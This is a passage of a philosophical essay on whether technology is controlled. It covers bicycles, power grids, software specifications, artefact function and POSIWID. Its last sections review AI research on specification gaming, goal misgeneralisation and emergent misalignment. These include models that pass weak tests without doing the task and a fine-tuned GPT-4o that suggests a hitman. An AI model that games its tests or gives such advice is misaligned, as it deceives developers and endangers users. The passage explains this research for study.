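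Pinch and Bijker found the same disagreement over the air-filled tyre. Its makers first offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists didn't see vibration as a problem. Spectators laughed at the fat tyre until they saw how fast it was on the racetrack. Racers then adopted it as a solution to the problem of going faster, which its makers had not originally meant it to solve.

The history of the bicycle is good evidence against Ellul, because efficiency could not determine which bicycle was best until people had settled what a bicycle was for. It is much weaker evidence that anybody was in control. Racers, tourists and manufacturers all pushed for what they wanted, and the safety bicycle that resulted was not any one group's plan. Winner also objected, in a later essay, that a history of the groups who shaped a technology tends to leave out the people who had no say in it. California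 farmworkers, for example, were never asked what a tomato harvester should do.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that people's influence over a technology depends partly on its age. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London, where the physics was the same but the politics differed. One large company came to dominate Chicago, while London, where local authorities guarded their independence, still had about 65 utilities and ten different frequencies around the time of the First World War.

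As a system matures, it acquires what Hughes called momentum. Investors have put money into power stations that will take decades to pay for themselves, engineers have spent their careers learning one way of working, and many people's jobs depend on the system continuing. Hughes insisted that this isn't autonomy. Britain did eventually unify its electricity supply, but it took an Act of Parliament in 1926, a new national grid and years of converting equipment to a common frequency.

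Because of momentum, people may not have all the powers in the control claim at the same time. While a system is young, they can change it easily but can't foresee much of what it will do, and by the time they can see what it does, it has become hard to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It makes control difficult but not impossible, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a technology is fine because we can always change it later.

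Andrew Feenberg is more hopeful. He agrees with Ellul that technology is not neutral, but he argues that if some people's interests can shape a design, other people's can too. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, bursting boilers killed or injured thousands of people on American rivers. Shipowners resisted paying for safer boilers until Congress imposed strict rules in 1852. Engineers later came to see the safer design as simply what a good boiler was, and few people now think of it as a political decision.

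But boilers are a favourable case for Feenberg, because an explosion is hard to miss, everybody agrees that it is bad, and its cause can be found in the wreckage. The Skolts' snowmobiles did their damage slowly, and some herders benefited from them. Politics can reshape a technology when enough people notice a problem and agree on what it is, but many of the effects that worried Winner go unnoticed or remain disputed until late.

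### Nobody in control, or too many people

"Out of control" can mean that nobody controls a thing, like a lorry rolling downhill with an empty cab. It can also mean that many people control parts of a thing but nobody controls the whole. A traffic jam is out of control in this second sense, because each driver controls their own car but none of them can end the jam.

Most of the evidence supports the second meaning. The Skolts, the tomato growers and the London utilities all made decisions that had effects. The control claim was roughly true of each group within its own sphere but false of the overall result. The traffic jam shows how people can control every part of a system without controlling the whole. This doesn't mean that the whole has taken on a direction of its own, although Ellul's language encourages people to think so.

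Even someone with authority over a whole system may be unable to exercise that authority. *Autonomous Technology* retells an episode from 1 August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. Later that day, he heard that Britain might keep France neutral and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, there were 40 corps, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare.

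Winner adds that, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman, the army could have halted the plan. If she is right, the machinery was less rigid than its managers believed. The Kaiser had the authority to stop it but did not understand it well enough to overrule the man who said it couldn't be stopped. This is a variant of Wiener's problem of the operator who doesn't know when to use the off switch. The Kaiser knew when to stop the plan, but he had to rely on someone else to tell him whether he could.

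Which meaning applies matters in practice. If nobody has any control, people can only get out of the way. If control is scattered among many people, they may be able to regain it by coordinating, as the British eventually did with their grid. Scattered control also makes it hard to say who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

The dispute over whether AI development is inevitable depends largely on this distinction. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, takes the strong position that people choose the course of technology much less than they think. It notes that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact have developed similar techniques. It argues that competition will lead someone to automate the economy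 even if others refuse.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued against this kind of fatalism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people have held back despite reasons to pursue them, including human cloning, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. She also questioned whether AI developers are in a race worth winning, since a developer who believes the technology is likely to kill everyone, including himself, has little reason to build it first.

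Neither kind of example settles the matter. Independent invention is good evidence that if one person doesn't invent something, another probably will. It is much weaker evidence of when that will happen or what form the invention will take, and the bicycle and the early power grids suggest that the form can vary considerably. Human cloning is a weak precedent for restraint because it offers little commercial or military advantage. Nuclear power is a better one because many countries limited it despite the value of cheap energy, though they had other energy sources to fall back on.

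The best argument that technological development is inevitable is the one from competition, and it is an argument about people. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue, and its rivals can reason the same way. No company can stop the others by stopping its own work. That may well be enough to keep development going, but an agreement that the companies trusted, or a law that bound them all, would change what it made sense for each of them to do.

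## What separates what a system is meant to do from what it does?

People still argue about what snowmobiles and tomato harvesters were for, partly because nobody wrote down everything their buyers and builders wanted. Programmers usually write down at least part of what a program must do, so it is easier to see where its behaviour differs from what they intended.

Suppose a clinic wants its nurses to see the most urgent patients first. The receptionist gives each patient a score, with 1 for the most urgent, and the clinic orders a program to sort the scores and show them on a screen at the nurses' desk. The only specification is that the output must be in ascending order. One morning the receptionist enters the scores 3, 1 and 2 for three patients. The program returns an empty list, and the screen stays blank.

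The program has met its specification. A list is in ascending order if no item is smaller than the one before it, and an empty list has no items to break the rule. The lists 1, 1, 1 and 5, 6, 7 would also pass. The specification's writer assumed that the output would contain the same scores as the input, as a human clerk would have, but the specification doesn't require it. If it did, only 1, 2, 3 would pass.

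### From a wish to an effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a scheme by Giuseppe Primiero that divides a computer system into six levels, from the client's intention down to the physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below it. Three of the levels (the algorithm, the source code and the machine code) are successive forms of the program, so they can count as one step here. Primiero and Alessandro Buda later pointed out that the scheme leaves out users, which is a good reason to add the system's effect in use as a separate step.

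| Step | In the clinic | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Nurses see the most urgent patients first | The manager also wants them to see patients strictly in order of arrival |
| Specification | "The output is in ascending order" | It omits something the clinic wanted, so an empty list passes |
| Program | Instructions for comparing and moving scores | A bug makes it return 1, 3, 2 |
| Physical run | One computer carries out the instructions on one morning | A faulty memory chip turns the 1 into a 5, so the most urgent patient goes last |
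| Effect in use | Nurses call patients from the top of the screen | Another clinic gives its most urgent patients a 3, so its nurses call them last |

These failures may look alike to patients, but they need different repairs. A new memory chip won't help a clinic with an incomplete specification. The other clinic would still have its problem if the specification, program and computer were all perfect, because its staff use the numbers the other way round.

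Errors can arise even between a program's text and its meaning. Turner argues in *Programming languages as technical artifacts* that a program's text alone does not settle whether the program is correct, because the language also needs a machine to run the text and rules that give it meaning. For example, the instruction `scores.sort()` is valid in two programming languages, Python and JavaScript. Given the scores 10 and 9, Python puts 9 first, but JavaScript puts 10 first because it compares them as text by default, and the character 1 comes before the character 9.

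### What makes a program correct

Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, distinguishes a specification from a model by what people correct when they find a mismatch. Meteorologists change a weather model that disagrees with the weather, whereas programmers change a program that disagrees with its specification. A model and a specification could therefore contain exactly the same sentences. Something is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

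The clinic's manager did not want a blank screen, though, so she will have the specification rewritten. Turner allows for this and calls his definition an idealisation. People revise a specification when it turns out to be physically impossible, too expensive, or wrong about what the client wanted. The client's wish therefore has authority over the specification, much as the specification has authority over the program, but the wish is harder to enforce. Anyone with the training can compare a program with a written specification, but checking the specification against the wish requires knowing what the manager had in mind, and she may not know herself until she sees the wrong result.

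Programmers have two main ways of checking a program against its specification, mathematical proof and experiment, and Turner's *Computational Intention* explains why they need both. A mathematician can prove that a program, treated as an abstract object, meets its specification. Only experiments can support the same claim about the physical device that runs the program, and they never cover every case. For example, a computer that stores each score in 32 bits can represent about 8 × 10²⁸ different lists of three scores, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

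Neither proof nor testing would have helped the clinic, because both can only find places where a program departs from its specification. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list always meets the one-line specification. This is easy to prove, and the program would pass every test derived from that line.

Many programs have no clear specification that their behavior could depart from. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found that computer scientists use the word in several overlapping senses, none of them universally accepted. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, points out that the idea of a malfunction relies on a specification separate from the code, yet large software systems rarely have a full one. Systems trained on examples also lack a full specification, and Buda, Manganini and Primiero address errors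 in such systems in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*.

### Can software malfunction?

Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which part of the machine breaks, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works properly but gives a wrong answer. In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero expanded this into a classification of errors at every level of a computer system. Conceptual errors are inconsistencies, such as the manager's wish for two incompatible orders. Material errors are failures to satisfy the requirements, such as the clinic's incomplete specification. Performable errors come from hardware, such as the bad memory chip. Fresco and Primiero conclude that what philosophers of artefacts usually call malfunction is only one type of miscomputation.

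In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways an artefact can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect from things of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One of their examples is a model of gas oven that cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor because the makers had left out a heat shield. They argue that ordinary car exhaust doesn't count as a misfunction as long as no comparable car can avoid it, and they expect that to change as clean cars become widely available.

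They argue that a copy of a program can do neither. A damaged starter motor is worse than other motors of the same model, but every copy of the clinic's program contains the same instructions, so no copy is worse than the rest. If one behaves differently, the fault is in the hardware. A program as a type can misfunction, but only in the loose sense that a comparable program does the same job without the side effect. The clinic's program would misfunction this way if it sorted the scores correctly but wiped the patients' phone numbers. Even then, they say, the real fault is a design error.

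A 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* included a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file that the operating system needs in order to start. Several thousand computers failed to start afterwards. Every copy of the update had the same fault, so replacing one copy with another would not have helped. The distinction between a fault in a type and a fault in a single item matters in practice because a company has to recall a faulty type but can repair a single faulty item.

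Another example from Floridi and colleagues is harder to accept. A programmer means to multiply two numbers but accidentally writes an instruction to add them. On their account, we should judge a copy of this program as an adder, and as an adder it works correctly. But a customer who asked for 2 × 3 and got 5 would probably disagree. They place the error entirely in the design and say that typically only the designer can be held responsible for it. If they were right, almost every case of software going wrong would support the instrumental view, because someone's mistake would have caused it.

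Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, applies the same reasoning to hardware. An AND gate switches on only if both its inputs are on. If a change in its voltage sensitivity makes it switch on when either input is on, it becomes an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes, because it follows the rule that its new structure embodies. He doesn't object to the word "miscomputation" in ordinary speech, and his argument is reasonable as a point about classification. But if we judged machines only by their present structure, no machine could ever fail, and we can call this gate faulty only because we know it was supposed to be an AND gate.

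In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute the claim that all software failures come from hardware or design. They argue that it depends on two false assumptions: that engineers completely control a machine through its software, and that a piece of software is self-contained. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and running it involves many other programs and people.

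The point about complexity is weaker than the researchers suggest. A design error that nobody could have found is still a design error, though it would be unfair to blame the designer for it. The point about self-containedness is stronger. Suppose the clinic's program also sorts patients by name, using the operating system's rules for alphabetical order. An update changes where accented letters go, and two computers with identical copies of the program now produce different lists. The program and the operating system each meet their own specifications, and no chip is broken. Someone could still call this a design error, but only by expecting the programmer to foresee every change that anyone else might make. The researchers' website, Understanding Software (2025), says there is usually no single, clear answer to who could have anticipated a failure.

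### What gives a thing its function?

We can't call the gate faulty without some idea of its function, and philosophers disagree about where functions come from. Two more events at the clinic help compare their answers. Before anyone repairs the program, a receptionist notices that it always blanks the screen, and she starts running it every evening to hide the scores from visitors. After the repair, another receptionist types in a false 1 for a friend, who gets seen first.

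The most obvious answer is that a thing's function is what somebody intended it to do. On this view, the program malfunctioned on the first morning because it was supposed to sort scores. The account of embodied values in the previous section also depends on what designers intended. But intentions alone are not enough. As de Ridder (2006) observes, a pencil cannot function as a laptop computer. It is also unclear whose intentions should count. If only the designer's do, the receptionist's evening routine gives the program no new function, and her colleague's trick is a misuse. If users' intentions count too, the program became a screen-clearer as soon as the receptionist decided to use it as one, and it is hard to say why her colleague's trick is a misuse.

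Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its *causal role*, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system it belongs to. This works well for hearts, which nobody designed, but less well for artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a phone app that is supposed to block nuisance calls but starts blocking the owner's friends. By Cummins's theory the app has gained a new function, but we would normally say that it has gone wrong. The theory also makes it hard to exclude side effects, such as the warmth of a phone during a long call. A defender can reply that a part has a function only relative to a capacity someone wants to explain, and few people want to explain how phones heat hands. That reply doesn't solve the problem of malfunction. If a program meant to sort patients only blanks the screen, it contributes nothing to sorting, so by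 this theory sorting isn't its function and it can't be failing at it. The theory would instead count it as a program that clears screens well. It can't account for misuse either.

*Selection history* explains failure better. In 1973 Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Karen Neander objected that this definition has trouble with broken items, which don't have the effect. Ruth Millikan instead bases an item's function on what its ancestors did. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped and that is why there are hearts now. Similarly, if a company adapted the clinic's program from one that had sorted lists for years, the clinic's program has the function of sorting even though it fails to sort.

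If someone wrote the program from scratch, however, it has no ancestors. Millikan solves this problem by going back to intentions, allowing a new device to derive its function from what its maker intended. On her theory the evening routine creates no function at first, but if other clinics copied the program because it clears screens, clearing screens would be the function of the copies. A misuse is then only a use that the history does not explain, whether or not it is wrong. Houkes and Vermaas (2009) say in *Produced to Use* that no existing theory of this type meets the basic requirements they derive from how people use and design artefacts.

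Their own theory starts from *use plans*. A use plan is a series of considered actions with objects, such as putting water in a coffee pot and grounds in the filter, that someone takes to reach a goal. Designers' main work is to devise such plans and communicate them to other people. A person is justified in ascribing a function to an object only if they believe that the object has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of it, and can justify both beliefs. They must also have communicated the plan or received it, with the designer's assurance, from someone else.

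Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper if it follows a plan that society has established, usually because recognised designers devised it. They treat whether the plan works as a separate question. Roughly, a malfunction is possible because proper use may not be effective. On the first morning, the receptionist followed the instructions and got a blank screen, so her use was proper but ineffective. Her evening routine is effective but not yet proper, though it could become so if the clinic officially adopted it. The false score is effective, at least for the friend, and clearly improper. The theory also lets a thing have several established functions, none of which has to be its real function. An aspirin tablet, for example, is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another.

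This is the best of the four answers for artefacts, because it doesn't confuse what works with what people accept. But a use plan has to be communicated, so the theory is less helpful when an owner keeps a purpose secret. The established plan for McCormick's moulding machines would have described how to make castings, but not his aim of destroying the union.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

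Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations, held that the purpose of a system is what it does. The maxim is popular partly because people suspect that systems have hidden purposes. In *Systems* (2024), Anil Dash gives a version for people who want to understand institutions: "the machine is never broken". Dash recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

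In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect. He also complained that people hardly ever use the maxim in harmless cases, and instead pick the effect they like least and declare that it was the purpose.

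Alexander's readers defended Beer, and he answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials). The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agreed, but he objected that the maxim presents this possible explanation as the only one. The problem may simply be hard, or several groups with different aims may have reached a compromise that none of them likes.

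Other readers thought Alexander had misunderstood what Beer meant by "purpose". One said that the maxim has nothing to do with anyone's intentions, and quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised people to work out a system's purpose from its behaviour, not from its stated goals. Another said that Beer wanted analysts to treat a system as a black box, because an outsider can't tell which of its effects anyone intended. Alexander accepted that this might be useful within cybernetics. But he replied that in ordinary life we know a good deal about people's aims from what they say, who lobbied them and what worried them, and that ignoring this evidence would be silly.

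His best argument is about prediction. A hospital would probably adopt a cheap and easy policy that cured more patients. But if its cure rate were heading for 70 per cent, it would dismiss anyone who proposed bringing the rate back to 66 by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. The theory that the hospital wants to cure people predicts both reactions, and the theory that it wants to cure two-thirds of them predicts neither.

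The defenders' best argument is that people who know a system's results and carry on have tacitly accepted them. One reader who made this argument pointed out that Beer, as a consultant, met clients who defended a failing system by repeating what it was for. The reader compared them to a man who keeps replacing the outdoor cats that coyotes eat, and who is by now more or less feeding cats to coyotes. The comparison shows only that the man accepts what happens to the cats, which may be enough to blame him. He doesn't want the coyotes fed and would be glad if they went away.

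Wright's idea about functions makes the defenders' point more precise. An effect is part of a system's purpose only if it helps to explain why people set the system up or keep it going. Carbon dioxide emissions don't help to explain why New York runs its buses, so they aren't part of the buses' purpose, however large they are. Breaking the union was part of the purpose of McCormick's machines, because it explains why he kept them.

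If the clinic still had its blank screen a year later, we would have to find out why. Perhaps the complaints never reached the manager, a replacement was too expensive, or the senior receptionist liked deciding for herself who went next. One of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would gladly switch if it could do the good without the bad. If someone offered the clinic a free, working program, a manager who had only lacked the money would install it, while the receptionist might find reasons to refuse. Alexander worried that an organisation may have no single answer, since its members want different things. That is true, but the disagreement would be informative. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a system always has more than one purpose and that these purposes often conflict.

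### Doing what it was built to do

When someone says that a machine did what it was built to do, they may mean that it behaved as its physical structure made it behave, that it carried out its program, that it met its specification, or that it did what the people who ordered it wanted. On the morning of the blank screen, all but the last were true of the clinic's program. With the bug that gave 1, 3, 2, the computer carried out the program but did not meet the specification. With the faulty chip, the computer did not carry out the program correctly, but its output of 2, 3, 5 met the original specification by luck because it was still in ascending order.

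Real accidents can cause the same confusion. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Turner (2018), in *Varieties of Correctness*, lists it among the infamous cases of software that contained mistakes, and counts software as incorrect when it does not conform to its specification. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes the fault as "built into" the machine. An operator who typed fast enough could consistently switch on a high-power beam. The two descriptions are compatible because the machine reliably did what its design made it do, although nobody had wanted a design that did that.

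A defender of the instrumental view can say that the Therac-25 did only what it was built to do, meaning that it carried out instructions people had written. This supports the origin claim but doesn't show that anyone wanted the overdoses. A critic can say that the machine did not do what it was built to do, because its designers wanted it to treat patients safely. This refutes the content claim for this case but doesn't show that the machine had a purpose of its own. Both descriptions of the accident are correct, though each side may believe that its own proves the other wrong.

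The ambiguity also affects who gets the blame. The programmer at the clinic could blame whoever wrote the specification, since an empty list meets it exactly. If she noticed the gap and said nothing, this is a poor excuse, because she knew what a clinic wants from a sorted list of patients.

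## Whose wishes does a trained system follow when it does what nobody specified?

The clinic's programmer could at least read the instructions that produced the blank screen. A modern AI system may have no such instructions, because most of its behaviour comes from training. People write a procedure that sets a great many numbers, and the numbers determine what the system does.

### How training sets the numbers

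A trained system is essentially a formula with adjustable weights, like those in Samuel's checkers program. Its designers choose the form of the formula, a set of data, an objective that scores the results, and a procedure that changes the weights to improve the score. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights, but an example with one weight is enough to show the steps.

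Suppose a shop wants a program to work out what customers owe, and its only record is a £2 order for which the customer paid £6. The designer picks this formula:

amount owed = w × price

She sets the weight w to 1 to begin with, so the program charges £2, which is £4 too little. Her objective is to make the square of the error as small as possible. The procedure works out how fast the squared error changes as w rises:

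slope = 2 × (amount charged − amount paid) × price = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. The procedure increases w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05, which gives 1 + (0.05 × 16) = 1.8. The program now charges £3.60. The next step takes w to 2.28, and after twelve steps it is about 2.996, so the program has learned to triple the price even though nobody typed in a 3.

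But the customer had paid £2 for the goods and £4 for delivery. Adding 4 fits the record as well as multiplying by 3, and the two rules give different totals only for other orders. A customer who buys £10 of goods should pay £14, but the program will charge £30. Training could not have found the right rule because the designer's formula could only multiply, yet nothing in the record showed that anything was wrong.

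Designers of language models follow the same steps on a far larger scale. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and the procedure makes those that earned a high score, or reward, more likely. Customers and researchers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples. The designer of the shop's program could have worked out its one weight by hand, but nobody can work out billions of weights that way, or tell from them what the model will do.

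### A weak test

Suppose a company wants an AI system to complete 100 programming tasks and writes a test for each. Training could produce either of two policies (rules for choosing actions). Policy A completes 80 tasks and passes 80 tests. Policy B completes only 40 tasks but passes 95 tests, because many of the tests are weak. For example, one test checks a sorting program on a single list, and B passes it with a program that prints the right answer for that list without sorting it.

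If training gives one point for each test passed, it selects B, which scores 95 to A's 80. If the company could have rewarded finished tasks directly, training would have selected A by 80 to 40. Real training changes the weights a little at a time towards whatever has scored better, and rarely compares two complete policies. Once the system happens to find a few ways to pass tests without finishing the tasks, training makes them more common.

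B does reflect a human wish, the company's wish for programs that pass its tests. But the company wanted that only because it thought a program that passed would be a finished program, and it would drop the wish as soon as it found out about the tricks. As Samuel would have pointed out, the tricks do come from the company's objective, but they defeat the company's reason for choosing it.

Researchers call it *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, when a system does well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Samuel prevented this when he stopped his checkers program from scoring positions by the number of squares on the board. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing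 the race.

The company can improve its tests, and they don't have to be perfect to help. At least 55 of B's passes are for tasks it did not finish. If the new tests catch 16 of those, B's score drops to 79, below A's 80. But a third policy that finished the same 80 tasks as A and passed one more test without finishing the task would score 81, so further training would still favour any trick the company had missed.

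### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also go wrong when its objective is exactly right, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed with a simple video game called CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent that starts each level on the left and has to get past enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

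The system would have earned the same reward in training whether it learned to fetch the coin or to run to the right-hand wall, just as tripling and adding 4 both fitted the shop's record. Researchers call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system behaves as if it had a goal that fitted its training but is wrong elsewhere. "Goal" here means only the outcome that the behaviour tends to lead to.

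Policy B scored well on the company's own measure, but the CoinRun agent does badly on the new levels even by the stated objective. Its run to the wall therefore fulfils nobody's wishes, stated or unstated. The nearest thing to a human source for that behaviour is the decision about where to put the coin.

The same researchers found that the error became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variety was enough, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a different method learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. The people who devised these remedies already knew what the agent was getting wrong.

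### Insecure code and bad advice

The tripled bill and the run to the wall are mistakes about the task in hand. But in February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments and several later ones.

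Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. One reply copies a file as requested but also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers had trained it to do.

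They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. It suggested trying expired medicines to a user who was bored, and a hitman to one who was tired of her husband. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. The misalignment rate was 20 per cent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. It rose to about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

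The rate depends a good deal on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original rate was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 preregistered questions.

In the original examples, an assistant quietly sabotages someone who trusts it. For the study's most informative experiment, a control, the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a harmless purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not show similar misalignment in the standard tests. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples mattered, not just the code.

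The researchers wanted both models to write insecure code, and both did. The models' other answers differed because of what the training examples implied about the assistant, which nobody had chosen to teach.

Later work has weakened the evidence from the control but not overturned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the harmless-purpose examples. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question included wording about preparing a class, similar to that in the training data. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent. Nadaf, working alone with a smaller model, found no benefit from the harmless purpose. The model's misaligned rate was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the purpose stated and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent without it.

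### How well the effect holds up

The basic effect has been replicated on other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent.

The size of emergent misalignment depends heavily on details that look superficial. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Advice may simply be closer in form to the test questions.

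Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with financial advice and then tried to reverse it. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the effect, and further bad advice could not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the effect could return. The first result alone would have led readers to greatly overestimate how easily developers can repair a model.

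### Characters in the text

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers the best-known explanation. A model that learns to predict human writing learns to write as many kinds of characters, including villains. On this account, training on a narrow set of harmful examples strengthens an internal pattern associated with a bad character, and that pattern then affects the model's answers on every subject.

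Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such patterns in four models. When they strengthened individual patterns, models that had been behaving well gave misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting the patterns the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

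If this is right, a model's bad advice comes partly from novelists and forum users who never imagined it. They chose their words, which supports the origin claim, but a novelist who writes a convincing poisoner doesn't want anyone poisoned. The link is also complicated, because training directly on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas training on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same material did.

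Nadaf tested the explanation by blocking a set of persona-related patterns throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random patterns of the same size made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented the broad change by preventing most of the training from having an effect. Adding the patterns to an untouched model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent, which is better evidence for the explanation.

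Other papers explain the effect differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had never had safety training, though they warn that the rates for that model are hard to interpret.

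Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions that resembled the training examples than to questions that did not. Models that they had only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. This is good evidence against a persona that appears in every context, but weaker evidence against one that appears only in some, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

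### Unpredicted and unpredictable

The word "emergent" can make this behaviour sound more mysterious than it is. Machine-learning researchers use it for abilities that appear in large models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from small ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says in its supplement that, as far as the researchers know, no one had predicted the effect. That claim is only about what people had foreseen by early 2025.

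Philosophers use the more exact term *weakly emergent* for a feature of a system that follows from the complete facts about the system's parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau illustrates the idea in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 rounds to settle down. As with the halving-and-tripling rule, we find that number by working through the steps.

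Some philosophers object that this describes only the limits of our knowledge. If a mathematician found a shortcut, the pattern would stop being emergent even though nothing about the grid had changed. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends a reading of emergence as a fact about the system itself. The dispute matters less for the question of control, because a designer who has no shortcut is in the same position whether or not one exists.

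Weakly emergent behaviour can in principle be predicted, given enough information about the parts and enough computing. None of the experiments gives any reason to believe that a trained model's behaviour would be unpredictable even then.

Some evidence now suggests that people can predict emergent misalignment without running the training. Li and colleagues measured how close 822 test prompts lay to the training examples in models' internal activity before the models' harmful training. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness after training was −0.73, where −1 would mean that nearer prompts always drew more harmful answers. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because the researchers averaged prompts in groups and reported each model's best-performing layer, though many layers showed the pattern. Developers can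 use the method to predict which prompts are likely to go worst, but not whether the training will cause a problem in the first place.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe medical advice. The rate of unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs, rose with the medical rate along roughly the same curve in five models. A developer who knows the curve can estimate one rate from the other. Predictions for models left out of the calculation were fairly good for unsafe advice and very good for flattery. But someone must first train and test several models to draw the curve.

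The effects of small changes to a prompt are harder to predict. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of questions and found that the harm scores for a single question varied by more than 50 points out of 100 on average. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict these swings. A more elaborate method predicted them better, but it used scores from the misaligned models, so it could not make predictions before training.

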